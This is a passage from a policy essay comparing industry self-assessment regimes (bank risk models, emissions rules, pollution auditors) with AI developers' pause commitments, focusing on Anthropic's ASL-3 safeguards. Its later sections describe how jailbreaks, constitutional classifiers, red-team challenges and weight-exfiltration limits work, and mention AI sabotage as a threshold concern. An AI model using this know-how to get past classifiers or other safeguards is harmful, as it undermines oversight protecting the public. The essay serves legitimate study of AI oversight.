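Under the 1985 guidelines, an owner had no investment comparable to a safeguard that would have let them keep both the birds and the full income from the trees. In the worked example, when no such investment is available, a harsher rule can only increase avoidance.

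### Banks that rate their own borrowers

While a landowner avoids a finding by changing the land, a bank can find a risk and understate it, which is closer to what the critics of AI pauses worry about.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses if borrowers default. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital because it is expensive. Until 2007, German banks had to hold a fixed amount of capital for each broad class of loan. Under Basel II, an international agreement, a large bank could instead use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank had to hold. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

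*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied how this worked between 2008 and 2012. Supervisors could not examine every model at once, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. During the transition, two banks could lend to the same firm while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar.

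For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults. When the estimates affected capital requirements, banks reported an average default risk of 1.8 percent, but 2.6 percent of the loans defaulted. When they didn't, banks reported 2.6 percent, and 2.2 percent defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

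Banks reported lower risk when they had more to gain from doing so. Banks with little spare capital reported lower risk than banks with more that lent to the same firm, and so did banks that depended more on income from loans. Banks also charged higher interest where they reported lower risk, an average of 8.8 percent against 7.9 percent. This suggests they knew these borrowers were risky, but Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

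The models that counted towards capital were slightly better than the others at telling borrowers who would default from borrowers who wouldn't. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, a change that a supervisor would easily have noticed. They underestimated defaults mostly on new loans. In 2009, they underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it.

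Behn and colleagues consider several innocent explanations and don't accuse the banks of fraud. A firm may borrow from whichever bank's model happens to overrate it most. Rigid rules may also have stopped banks from correcting models they knew were wrong. The interest rates count against an honest mistake, and loans under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom had lower capital requirements and higher losses. However, that last comparison is between simple averages, and the data were too thin to confirm it with full controls.

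The supervisors didn't notice because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, which left them little data on each, and they couldn't see the interest rates. Regulators later set a minimum for the default estimates and limited how far a bank's own models could lower its capital requirement.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. Several banks often share a large American loan, and each bank using the Basel II models had to send regulators its own estimate of the borrower's default risk. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan, using data on fifteen banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above it.

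Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, and across portfolios the gap between poorly funded and well-funded banks could reach one percentage point. The link was stronger for borrowers that were not publicly traded, where outsiders have less information and banks have more room for judgement.

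A bank with little capital may be more relaxed about risk, which would explain both its low capital and its low estimates. Plosser and Santos therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. But they measured each bank against its peers, not against actual defaults, so they can show that a bank was more optimistic than the others but not that it was wrong. Some of the banks were also still in a trial run, when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements.

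The two studies disagree about which borrowers' default risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest bias for the safest borrowers, and Plosser and Santos found it for the riskiest. Both teams explain their result by noting that, under the capital formula, a given cut in the default estimate saves more capital when the estimate is already low. For Behn and colleagues, this means that banks gain most by understating the risk of safe borrowers. For Plosser and Santos, it means that banks have to lower a risky borrower's estimate further to save the same amount. Because this explanation fits opposite results, it is not strong evidence of a motive. The link with scarce capital, which both studies found, is more convincing.

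### Carmakers and a deadline they could not test their way around

The best-known rule that sped up the development of safeguards is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent within roughly five years. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, published by MECA, the trade body for makers of emission controls, reports that lawmakers knew the technology did not exist yet, and that most of them thought only a fixed requirement would get carmakers to develop it.

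In the 1960s, California required pollution controls on cars only after several developers had demonstrated devices that worked at a reasonable cost. This gave carmakers little reason to hurry, since they didn't have to install anything until then. A safeguard-conditioned pause that applies only after someone demonstrates danger similarly gives AI developers little reason to look for it.

The federal deadline produced new technology. Carmakers put catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically, on most new American cars in the 1975 model year. Lead in petrol ruins the converters, so Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules from 1974 required unleaded petrol for cars that had them, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. Engineers also began to redesign combustion instead of only treating the exhaust, as Johnson describes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

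But the carmakers missed the original deadlines. The Act let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for one year if the industry couldn't meet them, and the carmakers asked for a suspension. The EPA refused in 1972. A federal court sent the decision back in 1973, partly because it thought that wrongly refusing a delay could shut down much of the car industry and so do more damage than wrongly granting one. The EPA then granted the suspension and set easier interim limits. Congress delayed the limits again during the energy crisis, and the EPA did so over fears that the converters emitted sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress moved the final limits to 1980 and 1981 and permanently loosened the nitrogen oxide limit.

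The EPA also struggled to judge whether the carmakers were telling the truth about what they could build. A 1969 legal settlement had barred the companies from sharing research on emission controls, which left what Vinsel calls an "information vacuum" in *Establishing the State of the Art*. So between 1972 and 1975 the agency did its own technical assessments and held hearings to question the companies.

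The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, in *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* (2005), treat the result as a partial success. Carmakers missed the deadlines but produced a catalytic converter in 1975 and a better three-way converter in the early 1980s. Gerard and Lave emphasise that such a rule depends on firms believing the regulator will enforce it. Every carmaker selling in the country faced the same law, so there is no comparison group to show exactly when converters would have arrived without it.

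Carmakers could not escape the Clean Air Act's limits by failing to look for pollution, because the limits applied to every new car from a fixed date and the government specified the test. In the terms of the worked example, detection was close to certain, so a carmaker had to either build cars that met the limits or persuade the government to delay them. The Act is therefore evidence for the forcing function only where the regulated firm does not control detection.

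### Paying the auditor differently

Elsewhere, governments have left detection to private parties and tried to make them report more honestly. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

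*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept the existing audit system.

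Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The new system also led the factories audited under it to cut their pollution, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

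The trial's random assignment makes it much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the woodpecker or bank studies. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether independent payment would have worked without the repeat measurements. More frequent inspection is also not always enough to reduce pollution. In a later trial in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), many of the same researchers had the regulator inspect some factories far more often, and average pollution barely fell. The extra inspections found many violations, but most were too small for the regulator to punish.

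### Lower penalties for firms that confess

Kaplow and Shavell argued that an offender should not lose more by reporting a violation than by staying silent. Plosser and Santos suggest applying this principle to banks' risk estimates, and the EPA has tried a similar approach with polluters. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a firm can avoid most of the punitive part of its fine if it finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and fixes it. The firm still gives up any money it saved by breaking the rule.

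Many firms have disclosed violations under the policy. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose theory of self-auditing appeared earlier, compared these disclosures with the violations that the EPA found itself. They concluded that the disclosed violations were typically minor, often failures to file reports or keep records. Perhaps firms that audit themselves rarely commit worse offences. A firm that finds something serious may also decide that disclosing it would cost more than staying silent, even with a reduced penalty, because of the clean-up and possible lawsuits.

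Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that factories were more likely to report themselves after recent inspections or other attention from regulators. Leniency seems to work alongside the threat of being caught rather than replace it. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that factories that reported themselves later had better compliance records. Because each factory chose whether to report, the better records might reflect the kind of firm that reports itself rather than an effect of the policy.

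### How far the results apply to AI testing

The table compares the five regimes with an AI developer that tests its own model under a safeguard-conditioned pause.

| Regime | Who does the detecting | Can outsiders check? | Was the remedy attainable in time? | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpeckers on private land | Government and wildlife biologists | Yes, but early cutting leaves nothing to find | No, until the rules eased in the 1990s | The birds and the public |
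| Banks' risk models | The bank, with a model its supervisor approved | Yes, years later, from actual defaults | Yes: raise capital or lend less | The bank first, then the public if it fails |
| Car emissions | Tests that the government specified | Yes | Partly: interim limits on time, final limits late | People who breathe the air |
| Factory audits in Gujarat | Private auditors | Yes, by measuring again | Often | Mostly the factory's neighbours |
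| Self-reported violations in the US | The firm | Partly, through inspections | Usually, as most were minor | Workers, neighbours and the public |
| AI testing under a pause | Mostly the developer | Only with access to the model, and then imperfectly | Uncertain for the strictest safeguards | Mostly people outside the company |

The bank studies apply most directly. A bank that estimates its own risk, and pays more when the estimate is high, is in nearly the same position as a developer deciding whether its model has reached a threshold. The German banks' estimates were too low even though the banks lost money when borrowers defaulted, needed a supervisor's approval for their risk models, and knew that actual defaults would eventually expose a bad estimate. A developer usually has weaker checks, so generous interpretation deserves at least as much suspicion in AI as in banking. The size of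 the banks' bias can't be applied to developers, because a bank gains a little from every small reduction in its estimate, while a developer gains only if its result falls on the safe side of a threshold.

For that reason, the Gujarat auditors are a better guide to where AI results might go wrong. They also had a fixed limit, and their false readings clustered just below it. If developers behave similarly, false results are most likely in the grey zone near the threshold. The auditors' accuracy improved partly because a technician could return to the same chimney and measure it again. Repeating an AI evaluation is harder because two competent teams can get different results if they put different amounts of effort into elicitation. This limits what outside evaluation of AI models can copy from the trial.

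The woodpecker study supports the idea that people avoid findings when they can't afford the remedy, and stop avoiding them when they can. But the landowners' method of avoidance doesn't carry over to AI. Cutting the pines destroys what the law was meant to protect, whereas a developer that avoids a threshold by removing dangerous material from its training data may have done exactly what the rule's supporters wanted. The harmful equivalent in AI is to leave the dangerous ability in the model and not test for it, which is much harder to detect than cut trees.

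The Clean Air Act's success doesn't carry over to a developer that controls its own tests, but similar postponements are likely. The court hesitated because enforcing the deadline might have stopped an entire industry. A government that had to halt a leading AI company would face similar pressure, and a company enforcing a rule on itself would feel it even more directly. The carmakers all faced the same limits, while a developer may have to pause alone.

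Of the practices studied in other industries, leniency for self-reporting applies least well to AI pauses. The EPA can waive a fine without making anybody less safe, because the firm still has to fix the violation. A pause burdens a developer mainly by making it wait for safeguards, and waiving that wait would let the developer proceed without protection against the danger its tests had found. A regulator could still spare a developer the fines or lawsuits that might follow an honest report, but the American disclosures suggest that developers would then report mostly small problems unless someone outside the company was also looking.

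## The safeguards Anthropic built to meet its ASL-3 standard

The best-documented claim that a pause rule led a developer to build safeguards sooner comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with protections it had never used before. It later wrote that its policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, described in detail how the policy had this effect.

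### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic's policy called for its third set of safeguards, ASL-3, once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard covered misuse of the released model and theft of its weights.

Anthropic's safeguards against misuse had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The company had to map the likely threats, layer its defences, have people attack them, and repair weak points quickly. It also had to monitor the results and set terms for trusted customers and for partners that run its models on their own platforms.

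The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, though employees were covered only within limits that later caused a dispute. The standard did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

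Neither requirement contained a number, so Anthropic had to decide how much protection was enough.

### Protection before proof

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be well below the threshold but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not tests showed a need, so that the safeguards would be ready in time and staff could start finding flaws in them.

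Opus 4 did clearly better on some of those tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model was past the threshold, but applied ASL-3 because it couldn't rule this out. It said it might remove the protections if further tests were reassuring.

With its safeguards ready, Anthropic had little to lose from this precautionary designation. It also kept looking for evidence, unlike the developer in the worked example, and supported a large laboratory trial. In February 2026, Anthropic described the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies end. Karnofsky said the company could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but had no compelling evidence that it was high.

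Anthropic began work on the safeguards long before the designation. In October 2024, seven months before the release, it published a plan with four layers: different access for different customers, software that screens conversations as they happen, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new attacks. The finished system followed that plan closely.

### How the classifiers work

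Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get around the refusals. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. When Anthropic first made its commitment, almost anyone could find and use one. The company concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it expected an amateur building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

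Anthropic's main defence is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check both the user's request and the main model's answer and block either if it looks dangerous. Anthropic first writes a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited ones, acceptable ones that touch on the same subjects, and clearly harmless ones. It then generates artificial conversations of each kind and trains the classifiers to tell them apart. Under the October 2024 plan, the classifier that checks answers would update its score as each piece of text appeared, so it could stop an answer partway through.

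At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some researchers, could apply for an exemption. More powerful classifiers reviewed conversations later, when speed mattered less. Anthropic also offered between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak.

When somebody reports a new attack, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it and trains a new classifier on them. This takes 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of testing, but deploying the classifier can take days.

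### What the tests found

In the first published study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

A public challenge followed, with eight questions about chemical weapons. To pass a question, an attacker had to get an answer with enough of the details on a hidden marking list. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four passed all eight. They needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

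Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that these results came from attacks on older classifiers. The classifiers in the released product may be easier to beat because they are smaller and tuned to refuse fewer innocent requests.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers contained less detail than an unprotected model's, but on the remaining question they contained slightly more, scoring 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers moved on as soon as they had passed a question, so the scores don't show how much a more persistent attacker could have extracted.

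For the version it planned to release, Anthropic ran automated tests.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks to make 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks saved from earlier testing | 98.3% (earlier classifiers: 93.1%) |
| Material from an internal trial about planning an attack | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert virology questions | 72.3% |
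| WMDP, a set of questions on subjects related to weapons | 64.6% |

The first two rows give the most direct evidence about jailbreaks, but they cover attacks Anthropic already knew about and are weaker evidence about new ones. The company didn't expect to block everything in the last two rows, because the designers of those tests left out the most dangerous questions. Attackers in the bounty programme and other tests found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had fixes for all of them.

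### What the classifiers cost

The classifiers need extra computing for every conversation they check. In May 2025 Anthropic described the amount for its own system only as "moderate".

The safeguards also refuse some harmless requests. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. But the share of harmless questions it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on sets such as GPQA-bio, a collection of graduate-level biology questions. Wrongful refusals mostly affect biologists. The share in ordinary use should be far lower, since few customers ask advanced biology questions, and Anthropic said it had reduced wrongful refusals considerably before the release.

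Anthropic's researchers kept working to make the safeguards more efficient after the standard took effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses probes, which look for warning signs in the main model's internal activity. The system also screens in two stages, with a first check that uses little computation and passes only suspicious conversations to a second that uses more. The British and American government institutes that test AI models, along with the research organisation FAR.AI, attacked versions of this system, so some of the testing no longer depends on Anthropic alone.

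### How Anthropic interpreted "robust"

In its safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledged that the misuse standard has several reasonable interpretations. It chose a "largely qualitative" one, which required it to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone build a weapon and place significant obstacles along them. It rejected stricter interpretations, such as covering every possible route or stopping every attack, because the burden would be too great for the benefit.

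Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered this tolerable because such jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers worse, and because an amateur would need help over a long period. A patient amateur could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked, although this would slow the project down.

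This left room for generous interpretation, but Anthropic published its reasons, so others can dispute them. The available evidence suggests that attackers who once needed only a quick search now needed days of skilled work, which is a large improvement even if the interpretation was generous.

### Why Karnofsky credits the policy

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like its policy. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to guard against jailbreaks.

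He puts at least as much weight on the work that followed the research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them as the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with complaints about wrongful refusals and decided who deserved an exemption. Partners offering Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous, and a few uncooperative teams could have left large gaps in the protections.

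All of them could see from the policy that the company had committed to the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments, and Karnofsky advised teams on what the standard required. He thinks that without the policy, some teams would have prioritized jailbreak resistance, others wouldn't have, and the result would have been weak.

In his view, writing the safeguards report also helped because it made staff collect information from across the company and see where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

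He isn't sure the result justified all the effort. Jailbreak resistance on a narrow set of topics took up a lot of staff time, and some of that time might have done more good elsewhere. His testimony is better evidence that the rule changed what people worked on than that it made them work on the best things.

Karnofsky also attributes most of the policy's effect to the publicly declared goal rather than the threat of a halt. Staff knew that leadership supported the goal, so anyone whose decision endangered it could expect objections. If he is right, the ASL-3 work is better evidence for publicly declaring safety goals than for committing to pauses. But he made this argument while defending a new policy that had dropped the pause. Nobody can use the record to separate the two effects, because the goal and the threat were introduced together.

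### Mixed results on security

Anthropic says it introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights must now give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. Company computers also block software that isn't on an approved list.

The most unusual measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A leading model's weights are a very large file, so a thief needs either a fast connection or a lot of time. As a hypothetical example, copying 1,000 gigabytes takes less than two minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, but more than a day at 10 megabytes per second. The slower transfer gives the security team a chance to notice and stop it. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until an undetected theft became very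 difficult. It also said the work had forced staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic expand its security staff and capacity faster, and he considers that good. He is less sure about its effect on the company's security priorities. The standard focused on protecting model weights, and he worries that Anthropic therefore neglected less glamorous work, such as the many small improvements that would protect it against a wide range of attacks. He considers the limits on outgoing data a reasonable bet, but not an obvious one.

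Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. He believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier version even without the limits on outgoing data, so it would not have forced much new work. In his view, the jailbreak target was both ambitious and achievable, while neither version of the security target was.

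The staffing figures are also unimpressive. Anthropic's standard set an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and when it took effect the company reported 5.2 percent in "security and security-adjacent roles". A year earlier, it had reported about 8 percent in security-adjacent work. The two figures may not count the same jobs, and the number of security staff may well have grown with the company, but the figures don't show that security's share of the workforce rose as the deadline approached.

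### The change eight days before release

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic settled the question about employees by narrowing the standard. The policy had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

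Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in its public version history and explained it in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The company thought that the danger from weapons depended on many people using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The policy's other ASL-3 threshold concerned AI that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. For that threshold, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself.

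An outside AI safety researcher accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute. He argued that the new definition might exclude a large share of the technical staff, and that nobody outside the company knew how many. He said it could also weaken protection against attackers who were still covered, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. He also disputed Anthropic's reasons for the change. For example, someone might steal a model for commercial purposes, and the copy could then spread to people who wanted a weapon.

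He also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own rule. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and he asked why Anthropic would change the wording if its security already met the old version. He offered some innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or a late review might have found a problem that the company then contained.

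No public record settles whether Anthropic was in breach. Karnofsky's account gives the suspicion some support, since he considers the strictest interpretation unrealistic for the time the company had. The episode is also awkward for supporters of the rule, because a company that writes its own rules can change a standard when part of it looks unattainable, instead of finishing the safeguard or pausing. Anthropic did at least change its standard openly enough for an outsider to notice within days.

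The new wording caused a further argument about the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. Critics said data centre staff and executives there could physically reach the machines and might extract the weights. Someone at Anthropic replied that he took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and could not find out why the policy used broader wording. On that reading, cloud company staff without authorised access would still count as attackers Anthropic had to stop. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but said he didn't know all the details.

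Anthropic had loosened the standard before. In October 2024 it replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with broader statements of what the safeguards should achieve, saying this would let it adapt as its understanding improved. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it reached the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could abandon it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy at any time, pointing out that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic accountable. The article later acknowledged that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy.

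### Did the rule cause the work?

Karnofsky is well placed to know what happened, but he isn't neutral. He helped to create policies of this kind and led the rewriting of this one, and the researchers who built the newer classifiers thank him for feedback. However, he volunteers several failures, including what he saw as pressure on staff to declare that later models lacked dangerous capabilities. He would probably have left those out if he only wanted to defend his own idea.

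Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Many of its employees worry about catastrophic misuse and might have built strong protections anyway. Regulation may also have played a part. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Those rules were finalized after May 2025, so they can't have compelled the ASL-3 work, but a company could have anticipated them.

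Commercial motives explain the security work better than they explain the classifiers. Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and business customers often ask for security certificates like those Anthropic holds. Anthropic says many of the new controls follow practices already established elsewhere. It would probably have adopted a good number of them without a policy on dangerous capabilities.

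A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons has less commercial value than much of the security work. It uses computing power, annoys some customers, and mostly protects people who aren't customers. Anthropic's October 2024 plan also included building classifiers for this standard, well before Opus 4 made the need urgent. The claim that the rule caused the work is therefore fairly convincing for the classifiers but weak for much of the security.

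The classifiers also met the conditions that favour building ahead in the worked example: the safeguard was attainable, Anthropic described the cost of the standard as reasonable, and later models could use the same protections. After dropping the pause in 2026, the company still promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. The threat of a halt was therefore not the only reason Anthropic kept them, although it may have mattered more when the company was deciding whether to build them.

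### What would be better evidence

The most useful evidence would be internal budgets, hiring requests and project plans from before 2025. These would show when teams asked for resources, whether they cited the policy, and whether managers had rejected the same requests before. Recollections from employees who opposed the work, or who have since left, would help test Karnofsky's account.

An auditor could also compare Anthropic's work on different dangers. The first classifiers covered biological weapons but not every kind of serious misuse. If work on the dangers covered by ASL-3 sped up after Anthropic adopted the policy, while work on dangers that staff considered equally serious did not, general concern about safety would be a less likely explanation for the change. Comparing companies is harder. Anthropic notes that some others have introduced similar biology classifiers, but several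 of them had similar frameworks, so they don't show what a company would do without one.

Anthropic's change of policy offers another test. Since February 2026 it has published safety goals without promising to halt if it misses them. By 2 April, it reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither is as hard as making a model resist jailbreaks. A closer comparison is its goal of developing an attack method that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. If Anthropic meets that goal about as quickly as it built the ASL-3 classifiers, the threat of a pause probably mattered less than publicly committing to a goal.

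## How Anthropic judged its higher thresholds and why it dropped the pause

Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards in time, but it saw no way to build the protections its policy called for at higher thresholds in time. Karnofsky thinks the policy then began to distort how the company assessed its own models. In February 2026 he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

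His account is the most direct evidence that a pause rule can distort a developer's judgement, but he had a motive for giving it. He had been pushing to replace the policy since February 2025, and dropping a pause is easier to justify if it distorts risk assessment. But the admission was also inconvenient for his employer, because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt every rule-out from that period. His report of the pressure deserves more trust than his assurance that nobody gave way to it, because people under such pressure can't easily tell how much it has affected them.

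### Safeguards that looked out of reach

The next weapons threshold, CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Two more thresholds concerned AI research. According to Williams and Freund, a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

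Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required fairly little of Anthropic. It had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and it needed ASL-3 security, which it already had. Anthropic never specified the safeguards for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 in detail. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood them to include protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps preventing those attackers from jailbreaking the model.

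RAND, an American research institute, has graded the security a developer would need to stop different attackers from stealing a model's weights. Security Level 4 is meant to stop state-level attackers. Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers Level 5 "currently not possible", and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

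Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. Karnofsky believed the company could have the safeguards ready by then only if it stopped developing AI, possibly for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while its rivals kept developing AI.

The threat of a halt had produced a great effort on ASL-3, but Karnofsky saw no such urgency about the higher thresholds, where the goals seemed daunting and abstract. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste a lot of resources, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't arrive soon. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could also do the company enormous damage, with little public benefit that he could see.

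He concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. He compared this to running, where he gets a better five-kilometre time by trying to beat his personal record than by trying to beat the world record. He knew in 2023 that some of the targets might be unattainable, but he assumed that companies would push back on those or that everyone would "figure something out" later. He didn't expect people to treat the first version as a fixed promise.

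This is close to the case in the worked example where money can't buy the safeguards in time and a harsher halt can only discourage the developer from finding danger. But in the example the developer tests less, while Karnofsky describes pressure on what staff concluded from the tests.

### How Anthropic ruled the thresholds out

Until October 2024, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance. It then began to require a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or be far stricter than the danger justified. The change was sensible, but it left more to staff judgment, so any pressure on staff could have more influence on the conclusion.

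In November 2025, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 "does not cross either the AI R&D-4 or ...", as quoted in the personal blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025). Anthropic then qualified this finding. In his AI newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz described keeping the model at ASL-3 as a non-trivial decision. He noted that Anthropic expected to treat later models as ASL-4 for autonomy in practice, and that it was prioritising preparations for ASL-4 on weapons.

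Three months later, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross AI R&D-4 either. But it wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had difficulty judging these thresholds because its models had saturated most of its tests of research ability, meaning they did so well that their scores no longer showed which was more capable. The company therefore surveyed its own employees. An outside critic who examined one of the assessments objected to how Anthropic used the answers. By his account, the company concluded that a model hadn't reached the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

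If Anthropic asked 20 employees and five of them thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, the threshold would still count as ruled out. The critic argued that if a quarter of the people who use the model every day believe this, there is a substantial chance that they are right. A bare majority is a weak basis for claiming that a model is far enough from a threshold. The respondents also worked for the company that would bear the consequences of a different answer.

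For biological weapons, the critic thought Anthropic had ruled out CBRN-4 mostly on the basis of a text-based uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's written work on a task. Such a trial involves no laboratory work, so it can't show whether somebody could carry out a written plan.

These were weak grounds for important conclusions, and the pressure Karnofsky describes might explain why Anthropic accepted them. However, the same critic found the reasoning at least as weak on cyberattacks, where most tests were saturated and Anthropic neither stated a threshold nor argued for its conclusion that the risk wasn't catastrophic. A worrying result there wouldn't have triggered a pause, because the old policy listed cyber operations only as a capability to assess and required no safeguards for them. If the reasoning was weak even where Anthropic didn't face a pause, a shortage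 of good tests probably explains much of the weakness elsewhere.

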